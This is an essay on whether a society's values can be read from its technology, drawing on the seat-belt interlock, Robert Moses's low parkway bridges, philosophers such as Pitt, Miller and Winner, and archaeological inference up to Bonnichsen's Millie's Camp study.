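# Whether a society's values can be read from its technology

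## The claim that technology shows what a society values

People usually make things for a reason, and the reason usually involves something they care about. Historians, archaeologists and newspaper columnists therefore often infer a society's values from its technology, including aqueducts, grave goods and smartphones. Whether this inference is justified is partly a philosophical question and partly a question about how particular technologies came into use. Much of the difficulty is that "technology shows what a society values" can mean several things, some close to trivial and some very hard to believe.

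### The car that would not start

The ignition interlock in a 1974-model car sold in the United States is a good test case. Its sensors detected whether anyone was sitting in front and whether the belts had been pulled out, and the engine would not start until the people in the front seats had first sat down and then buckled up.

An observer with only the car to go on could conclude that its makers put survival above convenience, or that its drivers were careless with their lives, since nobody fits a lock to prevent behavior that never happens. The observer could also conclude that the authorities were used to forcing people to do what was good for them. If the owner had disconnected the wiring, as many did, the observer might decide that these people prized their liberty, or just hated being nagged. Each of these readings fits the car, but they cannot all be true of the same people.

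The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, required seat-belt interlocks from August 1973 in new passenger vehicles that had no automatic crash protection. The National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions, put belt use at the time at only 12 to 15 percent. No law required anyone to wear a belt, many motorists found belts clumsy, and the seat sensors were unreliable. So many angry drivers wrote to Congress that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as TIME reported in *A No to Belts and Bags*. About a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks.

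The regulators, many of the drivers and most of the legislators had different priorities, but an observer can't tell those differences from the car.

### Three claims that sound alike

A value is a standard by which a person or group ranks some states of affairs above others, such as arriving safely above arriving quickly. This definition is descriptive, whereas Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that philosophers generally use the word for what ought to be promoted in the world. Machines could at most show what people ranked highly, not that people were right to rank it so.

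An artifact is a material object or technical system that someone makes to perform a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the usual philosophical conditions: the maker produces the thing intentionally, modifies some material in doing so, and has a purpose for it. Archaeologists use a broader definition, in which a discarded flint chip matters as much as the scraper it came from, and so does a shell that somebody used as a scraper without altering it. The broader definition is useful for reading values from objects because what people throw away or tamper with can reveal as much as what they set out to make.

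Three claims need to be distinguished. The strongest is the identity claim, that a society's values either are its technologies or are fixed by them. The second version is close to technological determinism, the view that a society's technology largely fixes its institutions and values. Both versions imply that there is no gap between what a society has and what it cares about, which is hard to reconcile with the interlock. Two neighbors could own identical cars and disagree about the device. Within about a year, the same country, with much the same cars and roads, went from using the interlock to make drivers buckle up to forbidding its own agency to do so. A determinist can fairly reply that one short-lived gadget is too small to test a theory about whole ways of life, and that the automobile itself may have shaped what Americans meant by freedom. But a determinist who replies this way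 gives up on reading values from particular objects, which is what people usually want to do.

The embodiment claim is that some individual artifacts carry values in their design. It contradicts the value-neutrality thesis, which is that artifacts contain no values and only their uses can be judged good or bad. Seat belts are a famous example. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) described trying to drive off without a belt, putting up with the alarm for twenty seconds and giving in. He asked whether the morality was in the driver or in the artifact, and answered that people delegate "values, duties, and ethics" to objects, much as they delegate physical work to a hinge. Yet Latour also denied that the belt reflects society. Its designers had to reconcile contradictory demands (hold the body firmly, release it in a fraction of a second), and the belt was a compromise between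 them. Someone can therefore accept that a seat belt carries a moral rule and still deny that it reflects the people wearing it.

The modest version of the claim, the evidence claim, is that artifacts support fallible conclusions about values. An object is evidence for a value if it is more likely to appear where people hold that value than where they do not, and the bigger the difference, the better the evidence. Seat-belt interlocks would have appeared in 1974 whether most drivers wanted to be made to buckle up or hated the idea, because a federal agency required them, and it did so without extensive study or pilot testing, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The interlock is therefore very weak evidence of what drivers valued, but good evidence of what the agency valued.

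The evidence claim does not depend on the embodiment claim. Nobody designed a disconnected wire to express anything, but it is still better evidence about the car's owner than the interlock is. Embodiment also doesn't guarantee much evidence about a society, since a design can carry a rule that hardly anybody outside the design office accepts. People confuse the claims because support for one feels like support for all of them. For example, a historian may find a memo showing that an engineer built a moral rule into a device, which is good support for embodiment, and then treat the rule as something the whole society believed.

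### Using a thing and approving of it

Adopting a technology means using it, whatever one thinks of it, while endorsing it means judging it good that the technology exists and is used. People who infer a society's values from its technology tend to start from adoption and conclude endorsement, without anyone noticing the shift.

People can use a technology heavily and still wish it did not exist. BSI's *Half of young people want to grow up in a world without internet* (2025) announced a survey of 1,293 Britons aged 16 to 21, which the national standards body's *Supporting a safe and secure world for adolescents* (2025) describes more fully. In the fuller account, 45 percent of respondents said they spent three hours or more a day on social media, and only 1 percent spent no time on it. Yet 27 percent would rather social media did not exist, so at least 26 percent of the sample must be users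 who feel this way. The survey also found that 47 percent (46 in the report's own chart) would rather be young in a world without the internet.

These answers need some caution, because people can wish for something without giving anything up, and a person might like the idea of an earlier youth for reasons that have little to do with the internet. The 27 percent figure is the better measure of endorsement because it concerns the existence of a particular technology. Even heavily discounted, it shows that a large minority can use a technology for hours a day and not be glad of it.

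People can also value a technology they don't use consistently. According to the National Academies, many American drivers would like to be wearing a seat belt in a crash but have never got into the habit of buckling up on every trip. Someone counting belts in use would mistake them for opponents of seat belts.

### Whose values are "a society's values"?

"A society's values" can mean the values nearly everyone shares, the values of the majority, the values of the people in power, or the values built into institutions such as laws and technical standards. People rarely say which they mean, but the conclusion to draw from the interlock is different for each.

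Nearly everyone in the United States in 1974 presumably agreed that it is bad to die in a car crash. The interlock fits that value, but an observer could have guessed that any society with cars would hold it. The interlock's distinctive feature was compulsion, on which Americans disagreed. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file of memoranda and letters on the bill that ended the requirement, includes a letter in which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare noted that many safety advocates favored the interlock while "a great many consumers are adamantly opposed." If a society's values are only the ones almost everybody holds, the interlock reveals at most an obvious one.

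The majority's view is harder to determine, because angry letters are not a representative sample. A 1978 national survey, summarized by the Transportation Research Board, found that the public preferred, by two to one, that the government require automatic crash protection in new cars rather than force people's behavior, whether through a device like the interlock or through belt laws with fines. Opinion may have changed in the four years before the survey, but the result suggests that most people wanted the state to protect drivers without making them do anything. If so, an observer who read the interlock as the majority's choice would be right that people wanted the state to protect drivers, but wrong that they wanted it to force drivers' behavior.

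The interlock is also a poor guide to what the people in power valued, even though a federal agency wrote the rule. NHTSA preferred air bags or automatic belts, and turned to the interlock as a stopgap when those were delayed. Congress, which had more power than the agency, then overturned the requirement.

Institutions can outlast the opinions that produced them. The law Congress passed in 1974 limited any required seat belt buzzer to eight seconds, though the Transportation Research Board could find no empirical justification for that figure. Thirty years later the limit still stood, even though belt use had reached about 75 percent and the National Academies were calling the restriction outdated. The length of the buzzer in a new car in 2003 therefore reflected a decision Congress had made in 1974 rather than the attitude of drivers at the time.

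The interlock is a fairly good guide to institutional values at the time the rule was written. It reveals the values of the powerful only when read with the paperwork, and it is a poor guide to the majority's values. This is partly because the government imposed the device. More generally, rules and standards act on a design directly, while majority opinion reaches it only through what people buy or how they vote, and either route can be slow or blocked.

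### From maker to members

Inferring what most members of a society value from an object depends on the connections between the maker's aims and the design, the design and its adoption, its adoption and its effects, and those effects and the members' values. Any of these connections can fail independently of the others.

In this case, the design reflected its makers' thinking well. Drivers had defeated the earlier warning buzzers by leaving the belt permanently fastened and tucked behind the seat, or by knotting it to keep it out of the retractor. The 1974 system therefore required people to sit down before buckling. This requirement shows that regulators expected the public to cheat, but an observer who didn't know the history would have trouble telling it from a quirk of the wiring.

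The adoption of a technology does not by itself show that people valued it. Someone who bought a new car in 1974 got the seat-belt interlock whether or not they wanted it, so sales of that year's cars are evidence that people wanted cars, not that they wanted interlocks.

The device increased seat belt use, but the effect did not last. The Transportation Research Board reports two counts of drivers on the road. In one, at 138 sites around the country, 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. In the other, in 19 cities, the figures were 67 percent and about 28 percent. Use then declined as more owners disconnected the device or found ways around it. Someone judging the society's values by how drivers behaved would have reached different conclusions early on and later, even though the factory-installed equipment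 was the same.

Even a stable effect on behavior would not show what people valued. A driver who buckled up in a 1974 car may have cared about safety, or may have just wanted to get to work. The removal of a technology is just as ambiguous as its presence. When the Department of Transportation recommended that the President sign the bill, it also asked for a public statement, because it feared that people would take the end of the interlock as a condemnation of seat belts. The department added that even critics of the interlock generally accepted the importance of belts. It had an interest in saying so, and the 1978 survey found many nonusers who thought belts were dangerous. But the worry was sound, because Congress had rejected only a way of getting people to wear belts.

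A long chain of inferences is weak even when each link looks decent. As an illustration, someone who is 80 percent confident in each of four links, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 41 percent confident that the whole chain holds (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This is why readings that feel solid at each step can be poor overall. A claim about what the regulators wanted can stop at the design, but a claim about the majority needs the whole chain, and most sweeping statements about what a civilization's machines reveal are claims about the majority.

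The same question matters for artificial intelligence. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that people disagree about what is valuable, and that someone has to decide which values to encode in AI systems and who has the right to choose them. If wide use of a technology does not show that people endorse it, the popularity of AI products cannot establish what a good outcome from AI would be.

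## How values enter the design of an artifact

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the value-neutrality thesis its fullest defense in a 2014 paper titled "Guns don't kill, people kill." Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but the general public and many engineers take it for granted, and Pitt's argument is harder to answer than his title suggests. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs it in three steps:

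1. If artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second premise by imagining the drawing of a highway overpass and asking someone to point to the value in it. Someone might point to the height of the overpass, but that is a number like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawing marks one as a moral choice and the other as ordinary engineering. Pitt asks of the supposed values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Someone inspecting the finished bridge would find only bricks, stones and pavement.

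He also asks whose values an artifact would contain. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, the players may see it as a step toward a professional career, and the students may see it as a symbol of everything good about the school.

A concrete ceiling illustrates the "trivial sense" in the conclusion. Suppose engineers have a well-tried way of casting one and somebody offers them a cheaper method. How much testing they demand before they call the cheaper method safe depends on how they weigh money against lives, so the ceiling they build reflects that weighing. Pitt accepts this, but he thinks we learn nothing special about technology from it, because all human decisions involve some such weighing.

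Pitt's concession matters more than his conclusion for anyone trying to read values from objects. An observer who could work out from a ceiling how its engineers weighed money against safety would learn a good deal about their values, wherever those values are located. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, explain that on Pitt's view, the design of a racist architect's bridge informs us about the architect's values, but the bridge itself makes no decisions. Pitt's second premise, that nobody can identify values from artifacts, is the real threat to the claim that artifacts are evidence of values.

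### Asking what a feature is for

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artifact embodies a value only if it does so because of its own physical properties. A rare stamp is valuable, but rarity is not a physical property, so the stamp doesn't embody that value. They give sea dikes as an example of an artifact that does embody a value. A dike is for protection against flooding, which is hard to distinguish from the safety that people build dikes to get, so anyone who correctly describes what a dike does also names a value. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting, and whether any good comes of it depends on what someone cuts.

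Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish intended, embodied and realized value. The engineers of a dike may intend to keep a town safe. The dike embodies safety if its height and construction suit it to that purpose. The town is safer only if the dike holds, somebody maintains it, and people don't respond by building houses on the lowest ground behind it.

This distinction deals with another of Pitt's arguments. He imagines that somebody builds low overpasses to keep buses out, and bus makers respond by selling lower buses, so the passengers get through. The realized value then differs from the intended one, but the design still promoted exclusion until the lower buses arrived, much as the seat-belt interlock promoted buckling up until owners cut the wires.

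Most artifacts are more like knives than dikes, and for these Miller proposes a test, which he calls the Values-Principle. An artifact may be said to embody a value if three conditions hold:

1. The artifact has a function that is value-laden.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. There is no other reasonable justification for those features.

A road sign that warns of danger passes the test. Warning drivers serves safety, the sign needs a recognizable shape and a reflective surface to do it, and nobody would have another reason to make it that way. Miller adds that a sign that is unreadable, or that flashes so much it distracts drivers, does not embody safety, whatever its message. The interlock passes too, since there was no other reason to connect a seat sensor to the ignition. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for the combination of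 features in the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, an example Miller takes from the philosopher Eric Katz. The furnaces had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to speed up the work, and they did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, because no mourners would come to collect them.

The third condition also gives an answer to Pitt's challenge about the drawing. The height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed look alike on paper, but an engineer can ask what each is for. The depth depends on the load the road must bear. If no engineering reason accounts for the height, it makes sense to look for another kind of reason. Pitt could object that this is reasoning, not observation. Miller replies that scientific observation needs reasoning too, since without theory the experiments that led to the discovery of the electron would be little more than descriptions of water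 drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

This is a good reply, but to apply the third condition, an observer must know what else could have justified the feature, and that depends on the prices, laws and customs of the time. Miller cites the dividers on city benches as a design against homeless people, since they stop people from lying down. But a divider can also be an armrest that helps an older person stand up. An observer can't tell just by looking at a particular row of benches whether that is a reasonable justification for its dividers.

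### Effects that nobody planned

The philosopher Michael Klenk bases his account of embodied value on what an artifact makes easy or hard to do, and relies less on why anyone built it. These effects come in degrees. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a scale by the sociologist Jenny Davis on which an artifact may rule out, discourage, allow, encourage or demand an action. On that scale, the buzzer in a 1973 car discouraged driving without a seat belt, and the 1974 interlock ruled it out unless someone altered the wiring.

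An account like Klenk's can cover harms that nobody intended. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1986, first published in 1980) discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry.

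The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the harvester. It made large-scale farming easier and small-scale farming harder to sustain, so on an account like Klenk's it can embody a preference for big farms. It does not meet Miller's third condition, because it cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, which is an ordinary reason to build it. More artifacts count as embodying values on the broader account, but an observer can therefore infer less from those values about what anybody wanted.

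Even the unplanned effects of a design can be evidence of values. Miller describes early color film, which captured light skin well and darker skin badly, and which photo developers calibrated against a picture of a white woman. The film is fairly good evidence of whom its makers pictured as their customers, even if they wished no one harm. Winner attributes the exclusion of many disabled Americans from public life to long neglect in the design of buses, buildings and sidewalks, and neglect is a sign of how much people value something.

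### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is the low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road, bridge and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred of them. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner claimed that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, so that poor and black New Yorkers who depended on public transit could not easily use the roads or reach Jones Beach, his public park. Moses also vetoed a rail extension to the beach. If Winner was right, Moses used the bridges to enforce a racial policy that no legislature had voted on.

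Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations and found no earlier source for the motive. In one, Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. In the other, Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled stopping on a parkway, measuring a bridge at eleven feet at the curb, and realizing at once what Moses had done. Only Shapiro claimed to know of an order, while Koppelman inferred the motive from the bridge's height.

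Joerges objected that parks commissioners all over the country banned buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles from parkways, which had begun as long, thin parks for pleasure driving. He knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers he wrote to added that it would have cost a great deal to build higher bridges for traffic that the rules already excluded. He also pointed out that the parkways were not the only way to the shore, since Long Island had a railroad and a dense network of ordinary roads. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a bus company's schedule from the summer of 1937 that lists several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. Joerges still called Moses a "structural racist," though he thought Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes.

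Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, thought that correcting the record in this way missed the point. They held that artifacts are essentially ambivalent, so there will always be another way to tell the story. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, quotes them as calling the tale "a form of urban legend" and warning against the idea that anyone had established Moses's true intentions. He replies that he never offered a definitive version, but that people who have to deal with roads usually need to settle on one. Woolgar and Cooper have a point about Moses's intentions, for which there is one direct witness, but anyone can measure the heights of the bridges.

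Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story that Robert Moses built low parkway bridges to keep out buses carrying poor and Black New Yorkers. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* summarizes his reasons: Moses copied the low bridges on earlier parkways in Westchester County, and all the early American parkways excluded buses for aesthetic reasons. In 2017, Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and History News Network reports that Campanella changed his mind.

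Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story is true, so he doesn't test the actual record against his own principle. His first condition is easy to meet, since keeping poor and black people away from a beach is plainly a value-laden function. Whether the second is met depends on how one describes the function. Low bridges are very effective at keeping tall buses off a parkway, even if a later official lifts the ban, but they are a poor way to keep people from a beach that they can reach by other roads.

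The disputed record matters most for the third condition. Before Campanella's measurements, the bridges seemed to fail it, because cost, scenery and the ban on buses were ordinary reasons to build low. But those reasons applied in Westchester too, so they alone do not explain why Moses built even lower on Long Island. Other factors might, such as Long Island's flat ground, where every extra foot of clearance requires longer approach ramps. History News Network also quotes an email according to which Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, attributed their height to cost. Even proof that Moses wanted to keep buses out permanently would not show whether he objected to black passengers, poor passengers, or large vehicles in a park. The Manhattan Institute argues that most of the people such a policy excluded in the 1920s and 1930s would have been working-class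 whites.

Nobody has yet shown that the third condition holds, so the Values-Principle does not support the verdict that the bridges embody racism. They may still embody it, because Miller offers the principle as a sufficient condition for embodiment, not a necessary one. The principle is also hard to apply to mixed motives. Moses may have wanted cheap bridges, handsome bridges and a white beach, and then a reasonable justification would exist alongside a racist one.

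The unusually low clearances of Moses's bridges are somewhat more likely if he wanted to keep buses out than if he never thought about them, so they lend Shapiro's story some support. But the case for a racist motive rests mainly on Shapiro's word and on other evidence of Moses's opinions. An account like Klenk's supports the firmer but narrower conclusion that the bridges favor people with cars, whatever Moses intended.

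Philosophers have kept using the bridge example anyway. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that it can serve as a thought experiment even if parts of it are false. That is reasonable for asking whether an artifact could embody a value, but a thought experiment is not evidence about New York in the 1920s.

Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that Winner's readers have focused too much on the immediate effects of single artifacts. In their view, the low bridges not only stopped certain people from passing but also helped build a world in which segregation became part of a way of life. The bridges could do this because they were stable and permanent, unlike social media algorithms, which change constantly. But this argument assumes that the bridges had a segregating effect. Joerges agreed that Jones Beach stayed white, but he thought black families could get there by many routes and had many reasons to go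 elsewhere. If Joerges was right, the segregated way of life might have lasted just as long with higher bridges.

### Technologies said to need a chain of command

Robert Moses could have built his bridges higher, but Langdon Winner thought that some technologies, which he called "inherently political," leave much less room for choice. His clearest example is the atomic bomb. He argued that under any government it must be controlled by a rigid, centralized chain of command, because it is too dangerous for its control to be unpredictable.

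Langdon Winner distinguished a stronger and a weaker version of the idea that some technologies are inherently political. In the stronger version, a technology requires a particular social arrangement in practice. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need obedience even after a workers' revolution, since mill workers have to keep time with the steam engine. In the weaker version, a technology is strongly compatible with an arrangement but doesn't require it. Advocates of solar power, for example, said it suited local self-government, but not that it made democracy necessary.

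It is often hard to tell which version applies. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that nineteenth-century railroads needed large managerial hierarchies because small family firms could not run them safely and on time. People who favored workers' self-management pointed to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Winner did not try to settle the matter, but he noticed that people tend to treat practical necessity as a reason to stop discussing justice or equality.

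If the stronger version is true of a technology, the social arrangement it requires reveals little about what people value. A country with atomic bombs will have a strict chain of command whether or not its citizens admire one, and Winner thought that democracies have to work to stop that mentality from spreading. The decision to build the bomb is better evidence, because it shows what the country's leaders were willing to accept in order to have one. But if a railroad could run just as well under its workers, the owners' choice of a hierarchy is evidence of what they preferred.

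### One bicycle, several meanings

Pitt's question about the stadium is still open, and it is hardest to answer when people disagree about what a thing is. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described such a disagreement in their 1984 history of the high-wheeled bicycle, or penny-farthing. Most early riders were young, well-to-do men who liked it because it was fast, thrilling and spectacular. Other people cared more about stability, which the later chain-driven bicycle offered, or about how a woman could ride in a skirt decently by the standards of the day. Some wanted to ban bicycles.

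Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility," and they found it again in the air-filled tire. To some people the tire meant comfort, and to others it meant poor traction and an ugly wheel. The argument died down once bicycles with air tires began to win races. People still thought the tires ugly, but they now had a reason other than comfort to want them.

Miller answers Pitt's question by comparing values in artifacts with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share the belief that it is, but it remains one even if a few individuals disagree. He argues that a cross in a church likewise embodies religious values even if a visitor attaches a private meaning to it.

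The comparison with a five-dollar bill shows that a little disagreement does not prevent an artifact from embodying a value. But it relies on nearly everyone treating the bill as money, and people did not agree in this way about the penny-farthing. Miller admits that the stadium is less clear-cut than the cross. Besides, people who agree that a bill is worth five dollars may disagree completely about how much money matters, and the second disagreement is the relevant one here.

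Miller's better reply is that physical features limit the reasonable interpretations. A university that did not care about football would not have built a stadium on that scale, and nobody could read the same things into a dozen dingy bleachers. Similarly, the pedals of a penny-farthing turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn but also put him higher off the ground. People could interpret the bicycle in different ways, but they could not reasonably think that its makers had put nervous riders first. We can learn from this about the makers and the customers they had in mind, but not about the people who did not ride.

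### Designers, sponsors and everyone else

Pitt's fallback argument was that values in technology are trivial, because every decision has values behind it. Miller replies that technology is different because it lasts. The New York subway has many staircases and few elevators, and making it fully accessible now would mean digging much of it up. Laws can also last a long time, as the eight-second limit on seat belt buzzers did, but Congress can change a law without rebuilding anything. Durability makes the values built into technology matter more, but it also makes them worse evidence of what a society values now. The shortage of elevators still keeps passengers in wheelchairs from reaching some platforms, but it reflects the priorities of people who died long ago.

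Even at the time of construction, any values embodied in an artifact would be only those of its designers or whoever paid them. Moses financed much of his rebuilding of New York with tolls from his bridges, which, Joerges notes, let him escape the control of the city's elected representatives. A signed order to keep black families off the parkways would therefore be damning evidence about Moses, but it would not show what most New Yorkers wanted. It might even be evidence of the opposite. Miller suggests that an open attempt to restrict black people's access would probably have met with opposition, which low bridges avoided. If Moses reasoned this way, he hid the policy in the design because he did not expect others to accept it.

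The features that Moses's parkways shared with others are better evidence of widely held values than the ones that set them apart. Many officials built scenic roads reserved for private cars in many places, which suggests that a fair number of planners and motorists wanted them. The Southern State bridges were lower than those on other parkways, which is evidence mainly about Moses and his engineers. An observer can tell the two kinds of feature apart only by comparing many roads, and may have no other method where the makers are unknown.

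## What can be inferred from objects alone

Historians can argue about Robert Moses's motives because they have his colleagues' accounts and a bus company's printed schedule. Most people who have ever lived left no such records. If a community had no writing and nobody remembers it, the only evidence of its values is its objects and the places where people left them.

The art historian Jules Prown thought that objects alone were enough to begin studying a society's values. In his 1982 essay "Mind in Matter," he defined material culture as the study of a community's beliefs, including its values, through artifacts. He assumed that objects reflect, consciously or not, the beliefs of the people who made, commissioned, bought or used them, and by extension those of their society. A passage of his in Ursuline College's *A Short Introduction to Material Culture* lists objects as varied as a hammer,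 a teapot, a city, a prepared meal and a tattooed body.

Prown's method has three stages. Analysts first describe the object's size, materials and decoration without using outside information. They then work out what it would be like to handle and notice how they react to it. Finally, they speculate about the beliefs behind it and look for other evidence to test their ideas. Someone studying a teapot might record a spout, a handle and room for six cups, deduce that one person poured for several others, and speculate that the owners cared about hospitality. Prown put speculation last because analysts have values of their own, and he hoped they would impose fewer of them if they began with their senses.

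The description and the deduction in the teapot example are hard to fault, but the claim that the owners valued hospitality is a guess. They may have cared more about who had the right to pour, or they may have had a large family. The step from the owners of one teapot to a whole society is supported only by the words "by extension".

### Why ideals are the hardest thing to infer

Christopher Hawkes, a professor of archaeology at Oxford, explained in 1954 why such guesses are so risky. He ranked by difficulty the conclusions that archaeologists can draw about people without writing. It is easy to infer how people made things and fairly easy to infer how they fed themselves. It is harder to infer how they organized their communities, and hardest to infer their spiritual life, including their ideals. Archaeologists now call this ranking the "ladder of inference," but Evans (1998) points out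 in *Historicism, chronology and straw men* that Hawkes never used the word "ladder" for it and gave it about half a page.

Hawkes explained the order as a progression from what is more generally animal in human beings to what is more specifically human. All animals have to eat, and there are only so many ways to flake a flint, so an archaeologist who knows the stone, the climate and the local game can rule out most possibilities. Ideals have no such limits. Hawkes remarked that nothing in North America's ecology could by itself compel either Iroquois institutions or the United States Constitution.

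He meant the ranking only for archaeology without texts, which for him was mainly the archaeology of the Old Stone Age. For later periods, he was willing to use even distant written sources. According to Evans, he thought that Homer, *Beowulf* and the Celtic sagas could help archaeologists interpret the single graves of prehistoric Europe as traces of small kin groups, each headed by an armed father. This is a bold use of the poetry, since it was written down long after most of those burials.

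Some later archaeologists, including Ian Hodder, replied that a people's symbols can be easier to grasp than its economy. Hodder's own work on the beginnings of farming tests this claim. *The Case Study in Archaeological Theory* (Lucas and Olsen 2022) describes his evidence from Çatalhöyük, a prehistoric settlement in Turkey where people painted leopards and hunting scenes on the walls of their houses and set the skulls of wild animals into them. Wild animals almost certainly mattered to these people. Hodder also argued that they were symbolically taming the wild by bringing it indoors, at a time when they had to tame themselves to the constraints of farming. That may be right, but the same evidence would also fit residents who admired leopards, feared them, or just enjoyed hunting. Hodder is right that objects can show what a people paid attention to, but they are much less useful for working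 out how it ranked one thing against another, which is what "value" means here.

### How much one object should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far an object should raise anyone's confidence that a community held a value, given how likely the object is with and without that value. If V is the claim that the community held the value and O is the discovery of the object, then

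P(V | O) = P(O | V) × P(V) / [P(O | V) × P(V) + P(O | not V) × P(not V)]

Suppose an archaeologist starts with a probability of 0.5 that a community respected its dead, and excavators then find a digging tool. The numbers here are invented. People who respect their dead need to dig graves, but nearly everyone needs to dig something, so the chance of finding the tool is 0.9 if the community respected its dead and 0.6 if it did not. The probability that it did rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

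Suppose instead that the excavators find a polished stone axe in a grave, one that took weeks to make and would shatter at the first blow. Most communities that respect their dead don't bury such axes with them, so the chance of finding one is only 0.3 if the community held that value, and 0.02 if it did not. The probability that the community held the value rises from 0.5 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01), or about 0.94.

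The axe is rarer than the tool both in communities that hold the value and in those that don't, but it is much better evidence. The axe is 15 times as likely to be found where people hold the value, while the tool is only 1.5 times as likely. Even if each find were independent of the others, an archaeologist would need about seven different useful tools to match one axe. The finds are usually not independent, because people who own one tool usually own the rest of the kit.

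The calculation depends heavily on the 0.02, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If rich families buried expensive axes to impress the neighbors, whether or not they cared about the dead, the 0.02 might be 0.2, and the probability would fall back to 0.60, no better than for the digging tool. Miller's Values-Principle has the same problem when an observer doesn't know what else could have justified a feature.

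With the same numbers, a missing tool can be more informative than one that is found. If the archaeologist knew that the community had no digging tools, the probability that it respected the dead would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas knowing that it had no brittle axes would lower the probability only to about 0.42. In practice, archaeologists can rarely be sure that a community lacked a tool, because wooden tools such as spades rot.

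### Choices that efficiency does not explain

Useful tools are poor evidence of values because people with very different values all need to dig, cut and carry water. The French anthropologist Pierre Lemonnier therefore paid special attention to technical choices that efficiency does not explain. He compared neighboring groups of the Anga, in Papua New Guinea, who knew about one another's techniques but made some everyday things differently. If two methods work about equally well with the materials at hand, something other than efficiency has to explain why neighboring groups choose differently.

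Edwin Dethlefsen and James Deetz studied how the popularity of three carved gravestone designs, a death's head, a cherub and an urn, changed in colonial New England between 1680 and 1820. All three mark a grave equally well, so better function can't explain the changes. Deetz later argued that changes in American houses and other objects from about 1760 reflected a new way of thinking, based on order, individuality and privacy. Lucas and Olsen ask whether he drew this kind of theory from the objects or saw the pattern in them because of the theory, and they think both may be true.

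A design that efficiency can't explain may still reflect habit rather than values. In 1899 the Swedish archaeologist Oscar Montelius pointed out that railway carriages kept the window shapes and positions of horse-drawn coaches for decades, even though their builders had far more space. An archaeologist who knew only the carriages might look for a belief to explain the windows, when the builders may have been copying what they knew. Habit is a less convincing explanation when people have to give something up each time they make a choice, which is another reason why expensive objects are better evidence than cheap ones.

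People can also care about something and hardly show it in their belongings. Among cattle-herding peoples in the Baringo district of Kenya, Hodder found that ethnic groups marked their differences strongly only where they were competing for resources, especially pasture. In other places the differences were barely visible. An archaeologist who dug in one of those places and found no distinctive objects would be wrong to conclude that people there didn't know or care which group they belonged to.

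### An archaeologist's reading of Millie's camp

In the mid-1950s the field archaeologist M. A. Smith gave a paper on the limits of archaeological inference. Chapman and Wylie discuss it in *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology* under the heading "An element of conjecture which cannot be tested." Inferences about Stone Age sites often do contain such conjecture, but archaeologists can test their methods on a site whose occupants are still alive.

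Robson Bonnichsen did this at a recently abandoned Cree campsite near the mining town of Grande Cache in Alberta, Canada, and published the results in 1973 as "Millie's Camp." He mapped the site, recorded the finds and worked out who had lived there and what they had done. Then he asked Millie, one of the former occupants, to judge his conclusions. Lucas and Olsen list his mistakes:

| What Bonnichsen inferred | What he learned from Millie |
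|---|---|
| Two families had lived in the camp, one with a boy and the other with a boy and a baby. | One family had lived there: Millie, her teenage daughter and her eight-year-old son, joined on weekends by her husband and two older sons. |
| The southern family spread into the northern part after the other family left. | Activity shifted north because someone had shot a deer and brought it to the camp for processing. |
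| One area was a horse corral. | It was not a corral. |
| A strip of rawhide was a snow goggle. | It was for stretching hides. |
| Pieces of wire were snares. | They were dynamite wire that had become playthings. |
| Carvings on trees may have been symbols of a nearby power line. | Millie's daughter had made them, without any such symbolism. |

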